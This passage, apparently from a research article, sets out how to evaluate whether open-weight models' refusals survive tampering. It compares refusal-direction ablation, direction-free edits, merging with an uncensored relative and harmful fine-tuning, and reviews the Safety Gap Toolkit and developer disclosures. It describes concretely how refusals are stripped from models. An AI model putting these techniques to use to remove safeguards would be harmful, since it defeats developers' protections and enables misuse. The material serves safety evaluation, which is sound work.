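A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it, but may gain more from one that can explain it or solve problems with it.

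Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than unfiltered ones after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, while a model needs no special knowledge to write abuse or try to comply with a harmful request. A model may even need examples of harmful behaviour in its training data to recognise and refuse it.

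Training filtered models on false information did not improve on filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents taught them enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

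Filtering also can't protect a model that already exists, because a developer has to do it before pretraining. It removes legitimate science along with the dangerous kind. The experiments covered one field and fairly small models that had not been trained as assistants. Most harmful requests, such as those for harassment or fraud, don't depend on a narrow body of knowledge that a developer could remove, so developers still have to rely on refusals for them.

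## What should a durability evaluation include?

A durability evaluation should pair fine-tuning with at least one weight edit that needs no training, because a safeguard can withstand one and fail against the other. SEAM, for example, survived its developers' main fine-tuning attacks but gave little protection against ablation. The table gives a fuller design, based mostly on published results. The merging test is an inference because, according to Casper and colleagues, researchers have not yet studied merging as an attack on models trained to resist tampering.

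| Change | Cost | What it tests | What it cannot show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, with several estimates of the refusal direction | Low | Whether refusals depend on a direction an attacker can easily find | Resistance to edits that don't use a direction | Published |
| Weight edit that doesn't use a refusal direction | Moderate, because it involves a search | Whether refusals that survive ablation also survive a different edit | Whether a longer search would remove more | Published, but with few repeats |
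| Ablation plus a prefilled opening | Low | Whether two weak attacks succeed together | What either attack does alone | Published |
| Merges at several weights with a relative that seldom refuses | Low if the relative exists, high if someone must train it | How fast refusals fade as the relative's share grows | The result with a different relative | Inference |
| Harmful fine-tuning, with several settings | Low for one run, high for a thorough search | What an attacker with suitable data can achieve | That no better settings exist | Published |
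| Ablation of a random direction | Low | How much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all | Whether a stronger edit exists | Published |

A developer with little time could run the quickest tests first. If plain ablation makes a model answer nearly every harmful request and leaves its abilities intact, the other tests can hardly find a worse result. They matter most when the quick attacks don't work. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which attacks such an evaluation needs, so a later version of this design might include fewer tests.

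### Choosing the edits

A durability evaluation should include several estimates of the refusal direction, because a single estimate can be badly wrong. On Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues removed 2% or 81% of refusals by ablating a single direction, depending on how they had estimated it. The evaluation should also include an edit that uses no direction, because a model that withstands plain ablation can still lose its refusals. In Young's tests, plain ablation had no effect on Gemma 4 31B, but Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which uses no direction, removed almost all its refusals.

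The test should also let the attacker adapt. Brugere and colleagues let theirs choose the layer and strength of each edit, and scored every defence against the strongest version that left the model coherent. They tested on requests that did not appear in INSEP's training data, and confirmed this with an automatic check. Testers should likewise use separate prompts to select an edit and to score it, or the edit will look more effective than it is.

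### Merging with a weaker relative

The merging test averages the safeguarded model with a relative that seldom refuses:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{weak}}$$

The tester then measures harm $H$ and ability $U$ at several values of $\lambda$. One way to summarise the results is the smallest share of the relative that makes the merged model both harmful and useful:

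$$\lambda^* = \min\{\lambda : H(\theta_\lambda) \ge h \ \text{ and } \ U(\theta_\lambda) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,U(\theta_{\text{safe}})\}$$

Here $h$ is the level of harm that the tester counts as failure. A higher $\lambda^*$ means that the safeguard survives more dilution.

There is reason to expect merging to weaken a safeguard, partly because averaging shrinks the weight changes the safeguard added and requires no training by the attacker that the safeguard could disrupt. In a similar case, merging a 10% share of the base model into the instruct version of Gemma 3 12B removed about two-thirds of its gain on a test of hateful language. Refusals may behave differently, but a tester who tried only equal averages could miss a loss that occurs at such a small share.

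In a merging test, combining the model with its own abliterated copy gives exactly the same weights as partial ablation, so it adds little to the ablation test. Merging with an uncensored fine-tune of the same ancestor would be more informative, as would merging with a checkpoint from before the developer added the safeguard. The developer already has that checkpoint, but if it is private, the merge shows what would happen if someone leaked or recreated it, rather than what the public could do on the day of release.

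Testers should also measure the uncensored relative's capabilities by themselves. If the relative is as capable as the merged model, an attacker has no reason to merge. Merging is dangerous when the safeguarded model is more capable than any of its uncensored relatives and the merged model keeps those capabilities but loses the refusals. If the merged model answers a question that the safeguarded model couldn't have answered even without refusals, the knowledge probably came from the relative.

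### A limit on lost ability

A damaged model can score as harmful without being useful, so the evaluation should limit how much ability a model can lose. Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score. When they raised the limit to 20%, they found more harmful versions of several models, with the largest increases on two small Qwen models. Because the choice of limit affects the result, testers should report scores at more than one limit.

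Hossain and colleagues justify using MMLU-Pro as their only test of ability by showing that when its score fell by at least 10%, each of four other tests also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. But a limit on the drop in MMLU-Pro is enough only if other abilities hold up whenever MMLU-Pro does. They didn't after one of Young's edits to Gemma 4, which damaged programming far more than general knowledge. Adding a programming or mathematics test would catch this.

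The limit should also count what the safeguard itself cost, which for TAR was a large part of Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score.

### A judge checked on edited models

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which searched for prompts that make Gemma models misbehave, illustrates how much the scoring rule matters. Counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful success by 2 to 3 times for prompts tested on the model they were developed against, and by 6 to 16 times for prompts carried over from another model. Those were prompt attacks, and the factor for weight edits could be quite different.

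A judge that matches human labels on ordinary replies may not match them on replies from an edited model, so people should label a sample of the edited model's replies. If the judge is wrong about 10% of replies, 200 labels are enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. Testers should count the refusals the judge misses separately from the replies it wrongly marks as refusals, because the two errors can cancel out in the measured refusal rate.

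### Repeats, averages and budgets

From repeated searches on two small models, Young estimated that the refusal rate after one search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If a tester runs $n$ searches on each of two models and compares the averages, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$9.2\sqrt{2/n}$$

With three searches per model, this is 7.5 points, so a difference of less than 15 points could easily be chance. Detecting a 10-point difference by the same standard would take seven searches per model. The true figure for large models may be higher or lower.

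A durability evaluation should repeat both the training of the safeguard and the attack. Brugere and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of defences against abliteration had repeated at most one of the two. A tester who repeats only the attack can't tell whether a good result comes from the method or from one lucky training run.

A safeguard's average and worst-case harm scores have different uses. Suppose one safeguard scores 0.8 for harm under all five attacks, and another scores 0.8 under one and 0.1 under the other four. Both have a worst case of 0.8, but their averages are 0.8 and 0.24. Hossain and colleagues interpret the average as a sign of how much an attacker might need to search for an attack that works. The average would be useful to a developer who wants to slow attackers down, but of little use once somebody has published a working attack.

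An attacker may make a single edit, or try many and keep the best. For TAR on BeaverTails, the result was 6% for one edit and 26% for the best of many. An evaluation should report both figures, along with the best result from the same number of random edits, to show how much of the second figure comes from retrying alone.

All these results depend on how much effort the attack is allowed. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure this effort in tokens, steps, computation or labour, with no agreed standard. Training steps can't serve as a common unit here because removing a direction by projection involves no training. Computing time and the number of edits tried would apply to every row of the table, although neither measures the skill involved.

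### The Safety Gap Toolkit

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which researchers at the non-profit organisation FAR.AI released in 2025, already combines fine-tuning and ablation. It measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. The toolkit multiplies the share $C$ of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy $A$ on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and compares the product before and after removal:

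$$G = C_{\text{after}}A_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}A_{\text{before}}$$

For $C$, the team wrote a new set of 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because existing sets dealt mostly with ordinary crime. They published no answers. For $A$, the toolkit checks which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer.

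The toolkit offers two forms of fine-tuning. One trains on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other trains on 50 or 1,000 safe examples to imitate accidental damage. It also ablates the refusal direction in the weights, but it doesn't merge models.

The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% to 85%. If every original model complied with 5% of requests and every version without safeguards with 95%, the gap in compliance multiplied by accuracy would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Actual compliance rates varied, and the original Llama 3.3 70B complied far more than the other original models,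 but the gap still grew with size. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same trend.

The product probably understates this growth. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP, so a model that knew nothing and answered every question would still score 0.25. If the scale is reset so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the smallest Llama model scores 40% and the largest 80%. Knowledge doubles on that scale, while raw accuracy rises by about half.

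The measure has other weaknesses, some of which the team acknowledges. It multiplies compliance on one set of questions by accuracy on another, harmless set, so it overstates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous tasks than at the harmless questions. None of the models had a safeguard designed to resist tampering. The largest Llama result comes from fine-tuning alone, on a compressed copy, because the toolkit couldn't edit models above roughly 300 billion parameters on the team's hardware.

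Some open-weight models are now several times that size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its strongest version matches leading closed models on many reasoning measures. If the trend holds at that scale, the gap should be even larger, but the toolkit's results cover only much smaller models.

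### Should tests measure capability instead?

One could object that durability is the wrong thing to measure. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. They add that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it isn't clear whether anyone can make safeguards resistant enough to be a real barrier. On this view, a developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals and publish the result, and should ask what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

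The objection seems right for the worst harms. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help with a biological weapon shouldn't rely much on refusals that last a few hundred training steps, or even on refusals that survive every edit in the table. Someone may find a better edit soon after the release, and the developer can't recall the weights.

A capability test reveals little about common harms such as harassment or fraud, because almost any competent model can write an abusive message or a scam email. Models differ in whether they will do it and in how much effort it takes to make them. Refusals can stop the many people who would type a harmful request but would never edit a model or look for an edited one. They also keep models from giving harmful help to people who didn't set out to do harm, and a company that adapts a model for its own customers would want to know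 whether those refusals survive.

Measuring capability also requires weight edits, because a tester has to get past a model's refusals to see what it can do. Some edits damage the model. In the Safety Gap experiments, a judge usually rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, while ablated models did about as well as the originals. A test that relied on fine-tuning could therefore underestimate the danger. A test that relied on ablation could too, because ablation can't teach a model anything, and a well-funded attacker could train the model further on specialist data. A capability test should probably use both methods and keep the higher score.

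Measuring a model's capability without refusals can help a developer decide whether to release the weights, while measuring durability can help it choose between safeguards once it has decided to release them.

### What developers publish

Few developers publish either measurement. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each developer. Only OpenAI reported tests on a tampered model, for gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that some developers may have done this work without describing it.

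Google DeepMind says it tested every size of Gemma 4, released in 2026, without safety filters and found minimal violations of its policies. Testing without the filters is sensible because users can also turn them off, but the report gives no results for fine-tuned, ablated or merged versions.

The omission matters because tests of the released model and an edited one can give opposite impressions. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, adversarial prompts succeeded 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4, the lowest rate of any generation tested, compared with 33.7% on Gemma 3. Yet Young's ARA edit left the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with almost no refusals.

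Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. Its model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, describes refusal training and rates the model's chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower. The card contains no results for modified versions, but it cites a separate safety report for its methods.

Meta's argument about biology and chemistry depends mainly on capability. Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on WMDP's biology questions, close to Gemma 4 31B (85.9%) and below Kimi K3 (89.1%), a much larger open-weight model. Meta concludes that the release is unlikely to make new threats possible. This reasoning could still hold if Muse Glimmer's refusals were removed, because people can remove them from the other models too. But it would be stronger with scores from a version that doesn't refuse, at least on tests with open-ended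 questions. Refusals on those tests can make a model look less capable than it is, as happened with gpt-oss.

Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for cyber and loss-of-control risks from those of Muse Spark, the more capable model it used to train Muse Glimmer. The inference applies to a Muse Glimmer edited to remove refusals only if Muse Spark's ratings were based on what that model could do, without credit for its refusals.

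### People who modify models under EU rules

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, assessing serious risks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, though this threshold is indicative.

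A weight edit comes nowhere near this. By a common approximation, training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ operations, and running it on $n$ tokens without training takes $2Nn$. Even if the Commission counted every operation used to find a refusal direction as training, the editor would reach a third of the original only when

$$2Nn = \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6ND, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = D$$

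The editor would have to run the model on as many tokens as the developer trained it on, which can be trillions. Ablation uses a small set of prompts, and a merge needs only a few operations per parameter. Harmful fine-tuning also falls far short, since it would have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did.

The compute threshold is a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes a model's abilities or risks. It works badly for refusal removal, which can change the risk a great deal with very little computation. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, which may leave room for exceptions, but someone who abliterates a model and publishes it would ordinarily not become a provider. Any duty to find out what such an edit does would therefore have to fall on the original developer, before release.
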